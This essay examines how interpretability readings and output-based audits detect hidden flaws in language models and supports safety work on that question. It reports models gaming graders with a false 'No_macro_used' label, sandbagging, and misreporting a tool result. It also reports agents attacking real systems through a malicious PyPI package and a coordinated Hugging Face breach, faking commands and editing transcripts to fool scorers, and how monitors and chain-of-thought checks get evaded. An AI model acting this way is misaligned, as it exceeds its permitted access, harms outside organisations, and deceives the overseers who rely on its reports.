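Researchers planted every flaw in these contests, usually by briefly training the model further on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues (2025) that such training changes a small part of a model's representations in an easily interpretable way. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more thinly across those representations, so tools that find a planted flaw could miss it.

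Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft of their study, when they trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This left the secret so prominent in the activations that internal tools worked unrealistically well on the secret word. For the published version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat. No internal tool then did better than about 4 percent on direct demands for the word.

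Training a model to hide a secret can also leave unintended traces. While building AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models with the stronger training against confessing sometimes finished a reply and then made up the user's next message. This happened because about 11 percent of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of a reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. An auditor who noticed the habit would have learned something about how the researchers built the model, but nothing about how to find a natural flaw.

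Text completion probably benefits from artificial traces too, so they don't necessarily favor internal tools. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team trained Cedar to underperform as a reflex, so Cedar never had to work out when to do it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that chose to sandbag might have to reason about which tests to fail and how, and that an auditor could look for this reasoning in its chain of thought. Cedar also may not represent itself as deceiving anyone, which would leave a deception probe with less to detect.

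The main argument for planting flaws is that researchers then know what an audit should find, so they can score it, even if imperfectly. When an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the audit missed something. To count false alarms, researchers also need good reason to think that some models are clean.

That argument justifies using planted flaws to compare tools, but the comparison holds only for the kinds of training that researchers have tried. In AuditBench, the same internal tools went from helping modestly to hindering slightly when the researchers changed how they trained the models to hide their flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them most resembles a future model with a flaw that nobody planted.

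## Internal readings in investigations of real misbehavior

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, auditors found flaws in it that nobody had planted. They could see from the transcripts what the model had done, and they used internal readings to look for the reasons. They had no known correct answers to compare their explanations with, so they had to check each one in some other way.

### A correct answer that the tool didn't return

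Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one transcript, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also told the model to report results accurately.

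The transcript fits two explanations. The model may have decided to misreport what the tool returned, or it may have worked out the answer itself and given the tool's result little weight.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations with an NLA. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and later looked back to that answer instead of the tool's. Some descriptions also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, not at the tokens leading up to it.

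The timing matters because a plan to deceive can help cause a deception only if it exists beforehand. A model computes the activation at a token only after the program has picked that token, so the activation at "491" can't have caused the model to write "491". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens picked up a similar reaction after the fact, showing "damn" when a model failed to suppress a thought that its instructions had forbidden.

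The NLA could still have missed a plan. On the blackmail test, its readings showed no sign that the model was suspicious, even right next to the model's written remarks about a test. The model also had the chance to tell the user about the conflict after writing "491", and the timing doesn't explain why it did not.

The researchers then used attribution graphs to check whether the model had relied on its own earlier answer. SAE features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the model called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the model's answer, but the features for 91 contributed more. This explains the answer of 491 without any deception. The NLA's output didn't mention deception, but that alone could not explain the answer.

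An auditor without access to activations could test the same explanation using problems too hard for the model to solve silently. If the explanation is right, the model should report the wrong number that the tool returns, because it has no answer of its own to report instead.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One user who got a Russian reply had mentioned vodka, but the word doesn't seem to have been the trigger. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

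The researchers counted references to languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned languages at random would have mentioned the others too.

The model seemed sure of the user's "real" language on very little evidence, so the researchers suspected that some of its training examples mistakenly paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for traces of the original language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

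This is the most useful of the Opus 4.6 cases because anyone with access to the data can inspect a faulty example without trusting the NLA. Finding the examples doesn't prove that they caused every switch. Proving that would require retraining the model without them. An auditor with only the transcripts might also have thought to search for English prompts with replies in another language, since that is the behavior itself. The readings also indicated that the model was drawing conclusions about the user long before it replied, which gave a reason to examine the prompts as well as the replies.

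### A false statement to a grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with the instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It wrote a script that used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top. The transcript shows that the variable was false, but not what it was for. The NLA's descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned a grader that would check the work and described the variable as a trick to mislead it, though the model wrote none of this down.

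If the descriptions are right, they identify both an action and its purpose, which is much closer to an intention than a word such as "leverage". But most people who saw a false label at the top of a script would guess that it was meant to mislead a checker. A verbalizer could likewise produce these descriptions from an activation that encoded only the label and the macro.

The J-lens would give an auditor less information here. In alignment evaluations, it has shown isolated words such as "manipulation" and "panic" that the model's output did not contain.

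To study this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the odd-number test on Opus 4.6. Without the formula that rewards even answers, the model always gave an odd number, as the user asked. With the formula, it almost never did, and it never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model knew about the reward, suspected an alignment test, and was considering both odd and even numbers but hadn't committed to either. Even in this simpler test, an auditor could have learned from the activations which options the model was considering, but not which one it would choose.

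The researchers generated five descriptions of the activation at the bracket that closes the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting steering vectors. Over ten repetitions, steering with this average produced odd answers more often than a random vector did, and the model always answered with a number. The random-vector control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance at that token would have had the same effect. But the result apparently doesn't hold on the public version of the model. It also gives the grader reading only indirect support, because it concerns a different model from the one that wrote the macro script.

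In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and wrote in over 80 percent of them that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from directions linked to this suspicion, misbehavior rose to as much as 8 or 9 percent, although most settings gave between 0 and 5 percent. Steering along random directions, again used as a control, had no such effect, so general damage to the model is a poor explanation for the increase. Such damage remains a possible explanation for the effect of ablating test-related words in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic thinks that recognizing the test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles, and does not take the steering result as a sign of scheming.

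### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models repeatedly wrote that the systems were simulated, and Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed this.

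In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it added a fourth incident and withdrew that conclusion. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. Its task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It spent much of the session trying to get an account on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, so that it could publish a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security vendor's database.

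To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognized its situation, the researchers showed each tool output from the session to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. Some difference is unsurprising, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked Mythos 5 during the session. But its reasoning did address the question in most of its actions, describing what it saw as part of a simulation in 72 percent of them.

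The researchers also paused the session at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 percent of its answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15 percent, even though evidence that the internet was real kept growing. When the researchers described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the model admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

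Next, they edited the transcript just before the model committed to the plan and let it continue. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real 88 percent of the time, up from 11 percent. But it still took actions outside its sandbox at about the same rate, roughly 45 percent of the time. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of runs.

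All of this evidence comes from outputs. Changing what Mythos 5 wrote about the real systems it attacked barely changed what it did, so it is hard to accept that it attacked them simply because it thought they were fake. Anthropic describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model privately doubted its own story. Besides NLAs, it used the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. The main results for Mythos 5 were:

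| Internal reading | Where the researchers looked | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt, such as "perhaps", in the T-lens | Sentences that called the environment simulated | 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text |
| "This is real" in NLA descriptions | 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation | 44 actions, or 19% |
| Rationalization in NLA descriptions | 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated | 103 answers, or 4% |

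The second result seems the most direct, because the descriptions contradict what the model was writing. At one point, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded. But "real" could mean that the page belonged to the actual company, or just that it had loaded properly and wasn't an error message.

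The NLA could also have supplied the judgment that the page was real. Its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually judged these outputs to be real. If an activation encoded only the details of the page, the verbalizer might draw that conclusion from them even though Mythos 5 hadn't. To test this, researchers could run the NLA on sessions where the checkout page looks the same but is simulated. If "real" appeared just as often there, its appearance in the readings from the incident would be weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 had doubts at the time.

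Anthropic gives a harmless explanation for the third result. When a model writes an argument for continuing, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize that text. Anthropic considers the readings inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what the model stated and its internal state.

The results were even weaker for the second model, an unreleased research model. It had spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. The NLA showed a consistent sign of rationalization at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real but kept finding reasons to continue. The readings of its original reasoning otherwise showed no evidence of hidden doubts.

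In 225 of 300 answers to a follow-up question, this model said that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those answers it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison is useful, but it may be too small to show much. If it covered only the other 15 answers, and rationalization were equally common in them, the chance of finding none would be

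(1 − 10/210)^15 ≈ 0.48

In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers inserted a notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model engaged with the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 percent. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The researchers could already read what the model believed about the target in its chain of thought, and the edits let them identify what its actions depended on.

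Anthropic says it puts the most trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is reasonable when the other tools are unfamiliar, but experience with a source doesn't make it accurate. The July account went wrong because it relied on the chain of thought. The edited transcripts did the most to correct it, and using them doesn't require honest self-reports or interpreting activations.

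Written reasoning can mislead an automated monitor in the same way. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, based on Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it caused. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and neither version would need access to activations.

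### The AI Security Institute's test

Mythos 5 also attacked real targets during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. This time, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, researchers recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

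Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the investigators as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", a question Anthropic also faced. In the institute's later replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated, which fits the pattern of biased reasoning that Anthropic found. The replications don't establish when the model understood what it was doing in the original runs.

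Anthropic has since published its own assessment of this incident. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites it as an example of the investigations that the company's interpretability team has invested heavily in. He argues that such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, a natural question for people who study activations.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

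The largest incident of the summer involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of it. Two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. Together they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

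The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own report and found no use of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. Someone at OpenAI may still have examined activations, but neither published report relies on them.

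The text showed the agents' plans for dividing up the work and their reasons for joining an attack that they recognized as outside their tasks. One coordinating agent wrote, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads chains of thought and wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, an output-based method could have given enough warning to act.

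There were also reasons to distrust the text. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. They researched ways to edit or delete those transcripts, and developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. METR found such fakery, all of it small-scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry notes that METR couldn't rule out having missed more successful attempts.

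Activations could have provided a separate check, for example on whether an agent represented a command as fake while writing it. But researchers usually obtain activations after an incident by running the model again on the saved text, which has to match what the model originally processed. If an agent had altered the record, the new activations would reflect the altered version. The investigators also had no way to query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

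There was so much text that METR's investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic faced an even larger search when it looked for further incidents of its own. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An NLA would need far too much compute for such a search, so it could help only after someone had found a suspicious transcript.

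### Looking for causes in training

An internal reading led researchers to faulty training data in the language-switching case, but Anthropic found no comparable single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It ran classifiers on training transcripts and found that in about 0.025 percent of training episodes, the model had justified reckless or dishonest acts by calling its environment simulated. The environment really was simulated in those episodes, so the model may have learned to expect simulations.

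The clearest clue came from training another version of the model. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic had left out some tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, partly because employees found the version without them more usable. The researchers resumed training from a midway point with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

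The company also built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat for rewards during training did so in 38 percent of runs. This result supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to such attacks, but not the idea that it caused the attack by OpenAI's agents.

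The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data and test what happens when developers remove parts of it. The Mythos 5 investigation shows the value of this access, because its best evidence about causes came from reading and changing the training. A description of the model's activations during the incident could not have replaced that evidence.

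### What models no longer need to write

These investigations depended heavily on chains of thought, which may reveal less in future models. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before it produces the next token. For longer tasks, it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, and an auditor can read what it writes. As models get better at silent reasoning, they can complete more tasks without writing down these steps.

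Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less to a monitor about what the model is doing than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Both findings are consistent with the AI Security Institute's conclusion that models are becoming harder to monitor.

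A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. Even if it doesn't, an attack like the one by Mythos 5 leaves a record of actions, nearly 1,900 in that case. Without written reasoning, auditors would mostly lose evidence of why a model acted. They might see that an agent had uploaded a package but find nothing about whether it thought the repository was real.

Lindsey gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. The team used to work mainly toward a complete account of how a neural network's parts produce its behavior. On December 3, 2026, it announced a focus on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize. Google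 DeepMind's team described a similar move toward practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Henry quotes that team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complex environments.

Monitoring is also harder than investigating, because a monitor has to raise an alarm before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. In the Mythos 5 session, a monitor might have reacted to an NLA description like "this is real" while the model was writing about a simulation. Before relying on that alarm, Anthropic would need to know how often it goes off during exercises that really are simulated.

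## The evidence a safety claim would need

An auditor who has read a model's activations could offer its developer claims of very different strength. For an email assistant like the one in the blackmail test, the auditor might claim any of the following:

1. The model represented blackmail at this point.
2. The model wrote a threat because it represented blackmail as a way to avoid shutdown.
3. The model has no harmful plan.

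The claim that a model has no harmful plan would help a developer most but is the hardest to support. An auditor can show that a model represented blackmail by finding that representation once. To rule out a harmful plan, the auditor has to consider every situation the model might encounter and every form the plan could take. A method that finds some plans may miss others. For example, the J-lens showed no numbers when Sonnet 4.5 was tracking the length of its lines.

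A reading should pass the same seven tests for each claim, but the tests ask for different evidence:

| Test | "It represented X here" | "It did Y because of X" | "It has no harmful plan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Texts that do and don't involve X | Cases where researchers know what caused Y | Models with known plans, and models with none |
| Causal effect | Useful but not essential | Changing X changes Y, and an unrelated change of the same size doesn't | The plans in the test models really do drive their behavior |
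| Error rates at the threshold used | How often the method reports X when it is absent | How often the method names a cause that makes no difference | How often the method misses a plan |
| Known coverage | Matters little, because the claim concerns one place | Other causes of Y that the method can't read | The share of all harmful plans that the method could read |
| Transfer to the audited model | Similar accuracy on that model | The same intervention works on that model | The method finds plans unlike those used to develop it |
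| Gain over output-based methods | X isn't already obvious from the text | Editing the prompt wouldn't reveal the same cause | The method finds plans that output-based audits miss |
| Replication by outsiders with access | They get the same reading | They get the same effect | They hide plans in models of their own, and the method finds them |

Error rates depend heavily on the threshold for flagging a transcript. If an NLA wrongly mentions a test in 1 percent of its descriptions, flagging a transcript after one mention in 50 descriptions flags 39 percent of the transcripts that should not be flagged. Requiring five mentions reduces this to about one in 7,000, but the method will also miss more real cases. A safety claim needs error rates measured at the same threshold it relies on.

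A causal test should also measure how much the proposed cause changes the model's behavior. Ablating test-related words in Sonnet 4.5 led to blackmail in only 7 percent of runs, so it would be too strong to say that the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose that 5 percent of models like the one under audit have a hidden harmful plan, and that a method raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the models without one. The method finds nothing in this model. The chance that it has a plan anyway is

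P(plan | clean reading) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

where π is the chance of a plan before the audit, s is the share of plans that the method finds, and f is its false alarm rate. For 10,000 such models, the numbers would be:

| | Method finds 80% of plans | Method finds 30% of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Clean readings from models with a plan | 100 | 350 |
| Clean readings from models without a plan | 9,025 | 9,025 |
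| Chance that a model with a clean reading has a plan | 1.1% | 3.7% |

A clean reading lowers the estimated risk by almost four-fifths if the method detects 80 percent of harmful intentions, but leaves most of the risk if it detects only 30 percent, even though the readings could look the same.

The value of a clean reading depends mostly on how many plans the method misses, and reducing false alarms barely changes it. If the 80 percent method never raised a false alarm, the chance of a plan after a clean reading would fall only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. False alarms do matter a great deal when an auditor has to act on an alarm, as with the lie detectors.

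Nobody knows the real value of π. If it were 20 percent instead of 5, a clean reading from the 80 percent method would still leave a 5 percent chance of a plan.

The share of plans that a method finds is also hard to measure. If a method found 8 out of 10 planted plans, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent, so the chance of a plan after a clean reading could be from about 3 percent down to 0.2 percent. To lower that chance to 0.1 percent, a method would have to find about 98 percent of plans. Researchers could show this with reasonable confidence by planting about 150 different plans and finding every one. AuditBench, by comparison, has 56 models but only 14 different flaws.

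Planted plans also leave out part of the problem. We can split the detection rate in two:

s = c · d

Here c is the share of harmful plans that take a form the method can read, and d is the share of those readable plans that it finds. If a lens finds 95 percent of harmful plans whose main ideas have single-word names, but only 40 percent of harmful plans are like that, it finds 38 percent of all harmful plans. When it finds none, there is still a 3.3 percent chance that the model has one. Researchers can estimate d by planting readable plans. To estimate c, they would need a representative sample of the harmful plans that models form on their own, which nobody has.

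### When two audits miss the same plan

A developer can combine an internal audit with an output-based one. Suppose that each finds 80 percent of plans and has a 5 percent false alarm rate, and that both come back clean. The value of the second result depends on whether the two audits tend to miss the same plans. If each misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

share of plans that both miss = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

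With m = 0.2 and a 5 percent prior chance of a plan, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Plans that both miss | Chance of a plan after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.1% |

The last column assumes that the false alarms are correlated to the same degree. If the two audits miss exactly the same plans, the second clean result provides no further evidence.

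There are good reasons to expect the two audits to miss some of the same problems. Both usually run the model on the same scenarios. A model might plan to steal money only when it has access to a real bank account. If no scenario gives it one, there may be no theft in the transcripts and no plan in the activations. A model that recognizes the scenarios as tests could look harmless to both audits for the same reason. Both audits can also fail because of the agent interpreting the evidence. In AuditBench, agents often had a good clue from one of their tools and still didn't guess the flaw.

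Audits of a model's internal activity and audits of its outputs don't always fail on the same cases. In *Telling FIBS*, a probe could distinguish false denials from true ones even when the transcripts gave a reader almost no evidence of which were false. To measure the overlap, researchers would need to report which planted flaws each method finds, because two methods that find the same number could have found the same flaws or completely different ones.

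### How training changes the readout

A method's detection rate can change whenever a developer trains the model further. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that shows how this could happen. The researchers reasoned that if a model thinks silently using representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it thinks, even when nobody asks it to say anything. In what they call counterfactual reflection training, they trained the model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it in certain contexts and asked it to reflect. They didn't train its behavior in those contexts without the interruption.

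The model's behavior improved anyway, with its score on a measure of dishonesty falling from 0.25 to 0.07. The J-lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in these contexts, and ablating them raised the score to 0.22, undoing about 83 percent of the improvement.

This is good evidence that these representations made the model behave more honestly. It is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to use the lens to rule out harmful plans. Developers routinely train models in how to talk about their values, and the experiment suggests that such training can fill the readout with ethical words. Those words came with better behavior here, but they might not in another model. An auditor who saw "honest" in the readout would have to ablate the corresponding representation to find out whether it affected the model's behavior. A model that had learned never to mention coercion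 might show fewer coercive words in the lens and still be just as likely to coerce someone.

Training can also teach a model to evade monitors that read its activations. Developers therefore need to measure detection rates again after any training that could have affected them.

In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared interpretability to a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training so they can check the result independently. On this view, developers should be very reluctant to train a model directly on interpretability readings, because the readings would stop being an independent check. This advice is sensible but may not be enough, because counterfactual reflection training used only the model's outputs and still changed the lens's readings.

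### How much assurance researchers expect

Amodei hoped that interpretability would eventually work like a brain scan, with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This approach is appealing because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear, but faking the internal processing behind its words would probably be much harder.

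Nanda (2025) writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he no longer believes this argument. He first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but later corrected this because Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make that claim.

Nanda's main objection is that the argument treats the flaws of output-based methods as fatal but assumes that interpretability has none as serious. Interpretability tools also have errors, and models can represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and are hard to separate. He thinks these problems would prevent very confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything.

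To get around the problem of proving a negative, one commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had captured more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. A further reply was that the "understood" part might not be safe either, because an SAE's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact values of its features.

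Nanda concludes that neither kind of method is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning safeguards with roughly a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He isn't very confident about this, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee. He also thinks interpretability is worth pursuing because it can provide a "de-correlated signal". In the calculation above, this means a low ρ, which can make a second audit valuable even if it misses many plans.

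He would combine it with output-based methods, such as asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, or editing a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. Anthropic's edits to the Mythos 5 transcript later showed how informative such edits can be.

Output-based tools have done well in contests with planted secrets, but one commenter cautions that companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into their model organisms. A commercial model might be much better at saying reassuring things about itself, and its activations might then be better evidence than its outputs. This is plausible, although the reflection experiment suggests that training a model to say such things could affect its activations too. Another commenter notes that research on AI control, which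 studies how to use models safely even if they are working against their developers, often avoids the question of what a model intends by relying on things the model is unable to do.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less about the value of readings than the titles of their essays suggest. A method that found 60 percent of plans would meet a goal of detecting "most" problems. With the numbers used above, a clean reading from that method would reduce the chance of a plan from 5 to 2.2 percent. That would be a real improvement, but far from enough to establish that a model is safe.

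In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned this more modest view into a research program. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drops complete reverse-engineering as the team's main goal and recommends judging methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success would be evidence of progress on a real safety problem. Its main example is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. The paper says the original tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. That is a strong reading, since most steering settings produced little misbehavior.

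The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a better argument for proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a given reconstruction error meant for anyone using the tool. They learned more by testing whether probes built on a few SAE features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't. An auditor relying on a lie detector or an NLA has the same problem, because a high reconstruction score doesn't show how many hidden plans the tool would find in a new model.

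Critics of the program worry that researchers will neglect deeper questions. One commenter argues that scientists often can't predict how a major discovery will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability takes extra work and must compete with output-based methods that don't, so research survives if it outperforms those methods, whether or not it explains anything. It also argues that NLAs fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor.

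A developer that wants to use a reading in a release decision this year has to show how often the reading is wrong. A deep but incomplete theory of the model wouldn't provide that error rate, though the critics may be right about how to do science over the long term. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the pragmatic direction too.

### From readings to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers write them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. A safety case for the email assistant might start with the claim that it won't cause serious harm in an ordinary office. The developer could then argue that the model has no tendency to coerce people, and separately that a monitor would stop any threat before it reached anyone. If the monitor is good enough, the developer can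 support the overall claim despite considerable doubt about the model's plans.

Anthropic first tried something like this in 2025, with a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. An internal team and METR reviewed it. Anthropic wrote that the report's core team largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern in them.

The risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 makes a longer argument. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims, which cover Mythos 5 among other models. The claims include the following:

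- Models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can use covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to cause little harm.
- Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.

The third item in this list comes closest to saying that a model has no harmful plan, although it leaves room for less severe plans or ones that appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic supports it with experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. In Anthropic's judgment, each of these alone supports "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they support "very unlikely".

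This kind of reasoning works if the four sources of evidence are reasonably independent. Suppose each source cut the odds of severe misalignment by a factor of three. Four independent sources would then lower even odds to 1 to 81. If they all depended on the same assumption, the odds might fall only to 1 to 3. Experience with earlier models, for example, is reassuring only if the audits of those models would have found severe misalignment. If those audits missed it and the new assessment uses similar methods, both would look reassuring because of the same flaw in the methods.

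Reading a model's activations is most relevant to the alignment assessment. It could reveal a plan that the outputs don't show, or that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic lists another limitation, that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Reading activations would not remove this limitation, because auditors can't read a plan in a situation they never create.

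The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows how developers now use internal evidence. Its 43 percent figure for evaluation awareness amounts to a causal claim about the model's behavior, but the figure comes from a judge's scores, not a causal test. Even the prevalence of evaluation awareness is unclear, according to cheema, because the card's wording is confusing and its results are incomplete.

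The 43 percent is still a reason to put less weight on good behavior in the audit, even if readers can't tell how much less. A low score would be much harder to use as reassurance, because readers would need to know how often the same procedure misses evaluation awareness that affects a choice.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed several of these arguments. Its follow-up questions during the review of the 2025 pilot helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor. A reviewer who had read only the finished report could easily have missed this.

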